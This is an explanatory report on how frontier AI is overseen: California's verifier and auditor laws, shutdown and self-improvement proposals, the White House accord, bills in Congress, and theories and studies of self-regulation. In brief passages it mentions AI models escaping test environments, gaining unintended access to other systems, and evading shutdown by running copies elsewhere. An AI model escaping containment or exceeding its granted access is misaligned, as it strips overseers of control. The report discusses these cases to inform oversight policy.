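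California's SB 813 creates independent verification organizations, private assessors that the state recognizes as competent to judge the risks of AI. The state's Government Operations Agency will choose them and has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria and application rules. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications, the tests they plan to use and how they manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organization that misleads it, loses its independence or fails to protect its computers.

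SB 813 lets a developer pay for its own verification at reasonable market rates but forbids any deal in which the fee depends on the result. This rules out the crudest form of bribery, but the verifier still has an incentive to please the developer because it wants to be hired again the next year.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. By January 1, 2029, the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry. From then on, auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. People can report an auditor's misconduct on the agency's website, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency estimated that the program in the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate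 Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

The rules on auditors' independence became looser during the debate. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law forbids auditors to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit. It also bans relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. Auditors could apparently still apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

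Supporters expect auditors' reputations to keep them honest. The Transparency Coalition, which backed both bills, cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The case is also evidence against their view, because the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts.

### What verification earns a developer

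The reward for verification shrank as SB 813 moved through the legislature. Suppose Heron's booking assistant deletes a patient's hospital appointment, and the patient suffers harm and sues Larkfield.

In an early version of the bill, Larkfield could have defeated the claim by showing that an approved private body had certified Heron at the time. Under a later version, the court would have presumed that Larkfield took reasonable care, but the patient could have tried to prove otherwise. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a judge or jury can weigh it along with the other evidence.

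The early drafts reflected a theory in which private regulators compete for developers' business under state supervision. They gave developers a strong reason to take part, but the patient's claim would have failed even if the certifier had been careless. The final law preserves the patient's claim and gives Larkfield much less reason to pay for an assessment. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from SB 813's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

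On August 24, 2026, the legislature also removed a planned standards commission and its two standards from SB 813. The commission's members would have come from business, academia, civil society, labor and government. They would have written a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for companies that wanted to exceed it. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven people could not understand every industry that uses AI. The Government Operations Agency will instead consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

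The commission was one of the main reasons supporters backed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had praised it because experts could update standards more quickly than legislators can amend a law. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, called the two bills a "thoughtful and durable framework". Fathom sponsored SB 813, and other supporters included Children Now, Oakland Privacy and the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog. They registered their support before the August changes.

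Technology trade groups mostly opposed SB 813. TechNet warned of a patchwork of state rules, because Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar but different plans. The Business Software Alliance (2026) still opposed the bill after the August changes. It objected that SB 813 requires no minimum experience from verifiers and that a state designation might give weak ones undeserved credibility. It also feared that companies would feel forced to buy voluntary audits, because a court could take an audit into account. To an outsider, the objection about verifiers seems stronger, because pressure to obtain audits is part of the bill's purpose if the audits are good.

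Two objections from different industry groups were also circular when combined, because a legislature that accepted both could never begin to regulate AI auditing. Business associations opposing AB 1405 argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. The Business Software Alliance later argued that California should decide where audits are necessary before it sets up a system for approving auditors.

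OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance. Three days before the alliance's letter, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the state to expand the safeguards in SB 53. The two positions do not necessarily show hypocrisy, because a trade group does not speak for every member on every bill, but they make it harder to tell what kind of outside checks OpenAI would accept in practice.

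### California's plan to take over more duties

In September 2026, after models had escaped from several test environments, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up stronger rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom also told agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

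The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on November 18. Four outside experts advised it: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the main changes:

- *Rules.* The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. At present, each large developer writes its own framework.
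- *Testing and verification.* Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.
- *Emergencies.* Developers would have to prepare verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown.
- *Self-improvement.* The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

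The shutdown power attracted the most attention, and CalMatters put it in the headline of *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Using that power would depend heavily on the developer. If Heron misbehaved on Larkfield's own servers, state officials could order a shutdown, but Larkfield's engineers would have to carry it out. The order would achieve little if Larkfield had no working shutdown plan, or if a copy of Heron were running somewhere else. This is a good reason to require verified shutdown plans before an emergency.

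Independent testing during training would also address the problem Europe is arguing about, because a state-approved assessor could examine a model long before it went on sale. But California would need many assessors, and the criteria for choosing them may not exist until 2028.

None of these proposals is law. The legislature would have to pass the main changes, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The announcement also had a political purpose. In it, Newsom accused President Donald Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

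### Promises at the White House

Newsom was attacking an agreement that Trump had signed with technology executives on September 29. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the agreement, called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as a continuation of self-regulation. The six companies that joined were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

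The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" over their models. Each also agreed to work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to study the internal and external auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes these terms. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists protections against models gaining unintended access to other systems, a clear response to the summer's incidents.

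On paper, the accord gives an outside auditor a larger role than SB 53 does, but it is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News repeated the phrase in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). If Larkfield had signed and then never hired an auditor, the government could not have fined it under the accord alone.

President Trump told reporters that the six companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A competitor has the expertise to spot a bad safety practice and might want to expose it. But it cannot normally see another company's internal tests, and all six may prefer a quiet arrangement to a public argument that leads to regulation.

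Trump also planned a committee of about 10 people to monitor the arrangement, and promised to consult the industry and then appoint someone to oversee it. The accord left room for a stronger system, stating that it might make sense to write its steps into law over time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the White House that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

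The accord demands less than the EU's Code of Practice, and the gap seems large, since Meta and xAI both joined the accord although they rejected all or part of the Code.

### Consumer law and the bills in Congress

Consumer law can give a voluntary promise some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public or treat consumers unfairly. If Larkfield advertised that an independent auditor had approved Heron's safeguards when no such audit had taken place, the commission could treat the advertisement as deceptive without needing a special law on AI.

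The commission has begun to use this power on frontier developers. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

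Federal investigators can compel answers under consumer law, but not under Trump's accord. Consumer law does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is acceptable. A company that promises little and describes its models honestly is also harder to accuse of deception, so relying on consumer law alone could discourage developers from making detailed safety promises.

Congress could give federal officials clearer powers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Like SB 813, it relied on independent verification organizations, but it made verification compulsory. Large developers would have hired a federally licensed organization twice a year and given it unredacted records and access to staff. A federal center would have received the results and could have referred problems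 to the attorney general.

By early December there were three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

- The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has revised, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

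Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own system. Putting evaluators inside every large developer would take far more staff than the department's existing testing center has.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it immediately, developers would release several more generations of models before then.

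### Britain, South Korea and China

Other countries give the state different roles. Britain has no general law on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers, while regulators for fields such as medicine and finance apply existing rules to the products built on them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks themselves, and gives the Ministry of Science and ICT the power to investigate. Fines under the law are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it releases a public service that could influence opinion. The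 company does much of the testing, but the Cyberspace Administration of China can keep the service off the market. Its reviews also cover political content, so their results do not reflect technical safety alone.

### Duties that exist only on paper

A law can require Larkfield to test Heron and an official to read the results, but reading the law can't show whether either of them did. As the RubyGems case showed, a developer can fail to file a report.

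This is hard to check in California because the reports are secret. If the Office of Emergency Services received no report about Heron in a year, an outsider would have trouble telling whether Heron had caused no serious incidents or Larkfield had hidden them. Illinois gives the public a little more information, but Larkfield would publish the summary of its own audit, and only officials could compare it with the full text.

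A law's strength also depends largely on how people apply its wording. According to Ziosi, one choice California still has to make is how detailed safety frameworks should be. Larkfield could publish exact thresholds, the tests it will use and the name of the executive who can stop a release, or it could publish several pages about its commitment to responsible innovation. Both documents would be called frameworks, and rejecting the second would take an official with enough time and technical knowledge.

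## What theories of regulation predict

Larkfield's engineers know far more about Heron than any official who reads their safety framework. Scholars disagree about how oversight should deal with this gap. Some would let developers lead, while others would have the state write and enforce the rules. Others would make developers hire licensed private regulators, or have the work shared under a threat of tougher action if a company cheats.

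### Letting developers lead

Larkfield knows which safeguards Heron could have and what each would cost, so it can probably make the model safe more cheaply than a government could. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite accept this argument up to a point. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they describe self-regulation that works well as the least burdensome approach for taxpayers and industry. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, went further and long favored leaving AI regulation to industry alone, according to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023).

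Companies sometimes behave well even when nobody threatens them. Braithwaite followed nursing home inspectors in places that never prosecuted anyone, and found that for-profit homes still often agreed to expensive improvements. Managers told him they agreed because it was the law, or because they thought the inspector was right.

The best objection is about incentives. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers profit from speed and market share, while other people get most of the benefits of preparing for failures. An extra month of testing costs Larkfield a month of sales, so it will tend to test too little.

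Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, concluded that 20% of firms would comply with any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply too, but only if the government credibly threatened the dishonest 5%. Defenders of self-regulation can argue that most companies obey rules anyway, but by Bowles's account that depends on somebody outside the industry who can make that threat. His figures may not carry over to AI, but if they did, one in 20 frontier developers would try to evade the rules, and a single one could release a dangerous model.

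Developers' greater knowledge doesn't entitle them to make every decision. In 1836 a private institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers, which raised few political questions because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. People disagree much more about what counts as a fair hiring tool. Hadfield and Clark use the term "democratic deficit" for leaving such choices to private bodies that do not answer to the public.

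### Plans that companies write and the state checks

Under management-based regulation, the state requires a company to plan how it will reach a public goal but lets it choose the methods. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) contrasts this with two more traditional approaches. A technology-based rule might require Larkfield to install a particular filter on Heron, while a performance-based rule might allow any filter that blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons. Under a management-based rule, Larkfield would have to identify Heron's worst risks, write a plan to control them and follow it. Officials would check both the plan and the company's conduct.

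Hadfield and Clark put nearly all current AI regulation in this category, including the EU's AI Act. One reason is that nobody knows how to write good performance rules for AI. Under Canada's rules for toys, a doll fails if its fabric catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimeters in seven seconds or less. There is no comparable test for whether a model is "robust" or "explainable".

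But officials who cannot measure safety will also struggle to judge a safety plan. Larkfield could hold every required meeting and sign every form, yet still leave out the most important risk. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that "good management" is an ambiguous standard. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can help, but are unlikely to have large or reliable enough effects to serve as the main form of environmental protection.

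Coglianese and Lazer reply that the approach can be effective, citing case studies from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. But it demands a lot of the state, because regulators have to intervene at several stages of production. If officials wait for a finished report after Heron's release, they can only complain about a risk that the plan left out, so they need to visit Larkfield during testing and ask about it then.

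### Rules and penalties from the state

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the law should be written for the "bad man", who obeys only to avoid punishment. If Larkfield's managers think this way, it makes little sense to let them draft their own plan. Supporters of state control can add that legislators, regulators and courts answer to the public, so they should decide how much risk or unfairness society accepts.

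China's standard for generative AI shows how specific state rules can be. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. An inspector can check these percentages easily, but Larkfield could also train Heron to pass such a test without making it much safer outside the test. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how the standard affects the quality and cost of Chinese models.

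Ayres and Braithwaite argue that detailed rules and heavy penalties can create a cycle in which companies look for loopholes and the state writes more rules to close them, while inspectors concentrate on simple, visible violations and miss deeper problems. Inspectors who always prosecute also offend managers who would have cooperated, and they spend their time in court instead of inspecting mines and factories. These problems are worse when technology changes faster than officials can update the rules.

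A defender of state control could point out that Chinese regulators turned the broad rules of 2023 into numerical tests by 2024, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has hired capable testers. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public employees have the incentives and support to invent new ways of regulating AI. The British institute is some evidence against that view, although it relies on developers' cooperation for access to their models.

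### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed regulatory markets in 2019. Under their plan, the government would decide what result it wants and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of them but could switch to another. The private regulators could write rules, monitor developers and collect fines. They would compete on cost and efficiency, but any regulator that failed to achieve the government's result could lose its license.

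Suppose the government wants to stop people from using models to make biological weapons. It would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company. A public panel of experts would assess whether the methods of each company applying for a license give high confidence that a model does not help terrorists. The panel would repeat these assessments and raise its requirements as attacks improved, while the testing companies competed to develop better and cheaper tests.

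A regulatory market would attract private investment into methods of regulation, which Hadfield and Clark think governments are bad at inventing. One private regulator could also hold licenses in several countries, even if those countries had different goals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on Hadfield and Clark's proposal and suggests that AI agents could let small private bodies do far more regulatory work. Early drafts of California's SB 813 had a similar design. In 2024 Schmidt came to support a market in AI testing companies, and a scientific panel set up by the United Nations now lists regulatory markets among its options, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

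Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and discuss two failures of oversight. Credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight, failed in the 2008 financial crisis. American aviation officials relied on Boeing to certify much of its own work and had too little money to supervise it properly. Two crashes of the company's 737 MAX killed 346 people.

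Hadfield and Clark reply that a government can audit the results and revoke licenses, and that private regulators have an incentive to expose rivals who cheat. It might also be easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, but this advantage is much smaller for frontier AI. If five regulators shared 12 developers, the government would have only seven fewer organizations to supervise, and it would still need its own experts. Each regulator would have two or three customers, so displeasing one could cost it a third or more of its income. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

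### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite think that regulators should both persuade and punish, and that the difficulty is knowing when to do each. They start with a model by the political scientist John Scholz. In it, a factory can cooperate with the purpose of a pollution law or evade it, and the regulator can be flexible or strict. The table gives the tons of sulfur removed and the cost to the factory each year.

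| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Factory cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Factory evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The factory saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. If each follows its short-term interest, the result is 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, though both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

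They can escape this trap if they expect to deal with each other again. In a strategy called tit for tat, the regulator starts out flexible, becomes strict when the factory cheats, and becomes flexible again when the factory reforms. A factory that cheats saves $1 million in the first year, but if it keeps cheating, it pays $3 million instead of $2 million in every later year. Ignoring interest, cheating saves money overall only if the factory expects to deal with the regulator for less than one more year after the first.

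The enforcement pyramid gives the regulator a series of increasingly severe responses. In one version, officials first try to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil fine, prosecute, suspend the company's license and finally revoke it. Most cases should end with persuasion, at the pyramid's wide base.

The middle steps of the pyramid matter because a regulator with only one drastic punishment can rarely use it. Officials who can take a television station off the air but cannot fine it will probably ignore all but the worst offenses, and the station knows this. The top matters too, because companies listen more carefully to polite requests from a regulator that could close them down.

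Ayres and Braithwaite propose another pyramid for whole industries, which starts with self-regulation. If companies abuse that freedom, the state moves to "enforced self-regulation", under which each company writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The next steps are detailed state rules, first with discretionary punishment and then with automatic punishment. The European Commission's power to write common rules if the Code of Practice had failed was a threat to escalate in this way.

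A large threat is expensive to maintain, and Braithwaite (2005) concedes in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* that it also requires a capable state. Even strong regulators may hesitate to use their full powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They argue that warnings have little effect once a company believes an order will never follow.

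In *Responsive regulation*, an overview on his website, Braithwaite suggests that weak states escalate through a network of other parties instead. For example, an AI Office with few specialists might ask Larkfield's insurers, large customers and nonprofit critics to press the company before starting a long legal case. This costs less but works only if those parties have reason to help.

### Capture and a third party at the table

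Regulators may also fail to punish because they have come to serve the companies they watch. Economists such as George Stigler developed this idea, called capture theory, in the 1970s. In Ayres and Braithwaite's version, lobbying makes officials care more and more about a company's profits. A little of this can be useful, because an official who understands Larkfield's costs may drop a pointless demand. It becomes harmful when the official lets Larkfield cheat.

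The conditions that help officials and companies trust each other also encourage capture. An earlier study by Braithwaite and a colleague found that Australian agencies were more cooperative when they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired many of them from that industry. Oversight of frontier AI shares most of these features. Agencies traditionally rotate their inspectors to prevent corruption, but this also breaks up useful working relationships. Rotation is also difficult in an office with only a few dozen specialists.

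Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is tripartism, which brings a public-interest group into the dealings between regulator and company. The group could be a union, an environmental organization or, for AI, a digital rights group. It gets a seat at the negotiations, all the information the regulator has and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. If officials ignored Larkfield's skipped test, the group could itself take the company to court.

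Giving other groups the same rights as the regulator makes capture more expensive. Suppose Larkfield would have to spend €5 million on lobbying to win over the regulator. If four groups had the same rights and each cost as much to win over, Larkfield would have to spend €25 million to win over all five, because any one it missed could still bring a case. A poor nonprofit might cost much less than €5 million. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that its members can replace leaders who sell out, or leave and form a new group.

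Companies might fear that activists will fight every reasonable compromise to please their supporters. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that exclusion encourages this behavior, because groups with no influence over results can offer their members only symbolic victories. A group without information also can't tell honest companies from dishonest ones, so it will sometimes attack the honest and miss the dishonest, which gives companies less reason to be honest. This is a good argument for sharing the regulator's files with the group, although for AI it would need vetted staff and secure storage, since those files might explain how to defeat Heron's safeguards.

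### How a second watchdog changes the sums

If Larkfield's annual turnover grew to €10 billion, the EU's 3% cap would allow a fine of €300 million. Skimping on Heron's safety tests would save Larkfield €30 million. If it cared only about money, it would comply only if the chance of detection were at least 10%, because the expected fine would then be at least €30 million.

If Larkfield skimps, state inspectors have a 6% chance of catching it. The expected fine is 6% of €300 million, or €18 million, so skimping still earns Larkfield €12 million on average. A fine of €500 million would cancel that gain, but it would exceed the cap on fines.

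Now add an independent watchdog with a 5% chance of finding the same violation. Larkfield escapes the inspectors 94% of the time and the watchdog 95% of the time. Its chance of being caught by at least one of them is:

1 − 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.107, or 10.7%

The expected fine rises to about €32 million, which makes skimping unprofitable. Neither the inspectors nor the watchdog could have achieved this alone. The margin is thin, though, because the watchdog needs a chance of at least 4.3% to have this effect.

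The gain disappears if the watchdog sees only what Larkfield publishes. Larkfield is unlikely to publish that it skimped, so the watchdog's chance of catching it falls to about zero and the total returns to 6%. Even if Larkfield carelessly publishes figures that don't add up, state inspectors can read them too. If the watchdog finds only violations the inspectors would have caught anyway, the total is still 6%. Ten more groups reading the same documents would not help. The watchdog needs its own evidence, such as access to Larkfield's logs or conversations with its engineers.

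The watchdog also needs a way to make officials act on its findings. If they acted on only half of those findings, the chance of a fine would be about 8.4%, and skimping would be profitable again. The right to go to court is therefore an important part of tripartism.

### Where AI strains the assumptions

The small number of frontier developers weakens both the threats at the top of the pyramid and competition between private regulators. If thousands of hospitals and banks have built products on Heron, withdrawing the model would hurt them as well as Larkfield. Officials may therefore hesitate to order it, and Larkfield may count on their hesitation.

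Tit for tat also requires companies to care about future dealings. Frontier developers meet the same regulators repeatedly, but a company may care little about a stricter regulator next year if it expects its next model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals, or if it is about to run out of money. Even a patient company has little to fear if the regulator notices cheating only after the model is obsolete.

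The most serious difficulty is that a fine cannot undo irreversible harm, which Bommasani and colleagues warn powerful AI could cause. A €300 million fine may make safety tests worthwhile for Larkfield, but it cannot bring back people killed in an attack planned with Heron's help. Mengesha adds that other industries learned to coordinate emergency responses through experience, which may not be feasible when accidents are severe and leave little time to react. Starting with persuasion and waiting to see whether it fails is a poor strategy if the first failure could be catastrophic.

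Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore let an outside supervisor block a few kinds of decision in advance, such as starting a very large training run or releasing a highly capable model. Developers would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its supervisor directly. The pyramid would still suit late paperwork or a missing copyright summary, where little harm would follow if officials tried persuasion first and it failed.

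## Experiments and statistical studies from older industries

Economists and management scholars have tested several of these predictions in older industries, where they could measure toxic emissions, injuries and false reports. Their studies cover four arrangements that AI policy also relies on: an industry code without penalties, self-policing alongside a regulator, state inspections, and audits by private firms.

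### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so careful firms suffered for others' failures. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that every member has to adopt.

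The code contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to carry out certain tasks and employ certain specialists, but each decided how much pollution to cut. Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but in the program's first decade it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Larkfield would be in a similar position if it wrote its own safety framework, set its own thresholds and reported on itself.

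King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether an industry code could work without sanctions. It might work if chief executives were embarrassed to lag behind their peers or if companies learned from each other. But it might also attract companies that wanted a better reputation without making the effort to earn it.

They used a federal register in which American plants must report their toxic emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and tracked how far its actual emissions were from the prediction.

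Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. That comparison relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the code did harm, and more confident that it had not helped members improve faster.

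The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Progress sped up after the code began, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have shifted critics' attention to non-members. If so, the code did some good among non-members, and comparing members with them would make it look less effective than it was.

A simple comparison of members and non-members is also misleading if dirty companies join because they need help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for influences on membership that do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, local pressure in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member without any local pressure there. A change in pollution at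 the Louisiana plant is then more likely to be an effect of the code.

With this method, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of cuts.

The exact figure is doubtful. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. The likely effect ranged from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase, so the code may have made no difference. The method also assumes that companies do not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, which some surely do. But no version of the analysis found that the code reduced pollution by much on average.

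### Fewer accidents, more pollution

The same two economists reached a much more favorable conclusion about safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. The estimate fell to 0.66 when they used a second method, matching members' plants to similar plants outside the program.

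The smaller estimate is easier to believe. In a presentation of the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran calculated that members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year without the code. Plants outside the program had 1.1. Members' plants were larger and dirtier, but a fourfold difference is a lot to assume. The main result was also statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is a loose standard, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at that level.

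Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a reason why the code might have prevented accidents without reducing pollution. They argue that accidents cost a company money through lawsuits and insurance, and that managers can prevent many of them by paying attention. Cutting emissions, however, often requires expensive new equipment, and several of the chemicals in the register were unregulated, so releasing them cost the company little. On this view, a code works best when it reminds managers to do something that already saves the company money. Larkfield might use a voluntary code to prevent crashes that annoy its customers, but the same code would be much less likely to make it delay Heron because it might harm people who are not customers.

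The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still presents the program as a success, reporting that as of 2024 its members' worker safety record was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. Raw comparisons like this can also favor non-members. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants had a higher rate of serious accidents than other plants, at 1.6 per 100 plants a year against 1.1. We can't tell from either comparison how the same plants would have performed without the program.

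### Adding an outside certifier

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warned against relying on codes without independent certification. The association had already begun requiring every member to have a third-party certificate in 2005.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado compared members' emissions with those of other plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect (*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic did the same for accidents and found no significant effect (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, 2018).

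One plausible reason is that certifiers could only check what the code required. A company with the right committees and procedures could earn a certificate without reducing its emissions. The annual compliance audits in Illinois could have the same weakness.

Certification also had little threat behind it. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programs need impartial evaluation and an outside force to discipline members, such as pressure from nonprofits or the prospect of government regulation.

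| Study | Plants | Years | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Emissions | Slower improvement or no clear effect |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Emissions | 15.9% increase |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | Serious accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | Emissions after certification | No clear effect |
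| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Accidents after certification | No clear effect |

### Promises made to a regulator

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers companies lower penalties if they look for their own violations, report them and fix them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked which companies keep their promises to police themselves in this way. They studied a sample of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003.

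Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through, which suggests that self-regulation may not reform the worst companies. The researchers concluded that self-policing can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

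Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to keep a promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Perhaps threats lead reluctant managers to make promises they do not intend to keep, or weaken the motives of managers who would have acted anyway. This finding is harder to fit into the enforcement pyramid, which depends on a threat in the background, and it suggests that regulators should be careful about how openly they make that threat.

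The study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be, because regulators did not choose at random which plants to watch closely. They may have chosen some for reasons that also affected how those plants behaved, such as their size or complaints from neighbors.

In a companion study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of these facilities. That saves inspectors' time, but it could remove the surveillance that makes companies keep their promises. The European Commission takes a similar risk when it supervises signatories of the Code of Practice more lightly. Relaxing supervision after a developer has kept its commitments for some time would be safer than doing so as soon as it signs.

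### Workplace inspections chosen at random

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so inspected workplaces often have more injuries than uninspected ones, which can make inspections look dangerous. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem because California's workplace safety agency had selected some of its inspections at random. They compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not.

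Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries than they would otherwise have had, and that their costs for compensating injured workers were 26% lower. Costs may have fallen more than injuries because the remaining injuries were less serious.

Levine and his colleagues detected no effects on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or companies' survival, although opponents of regulation often argue that it destroys jobs. The study could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

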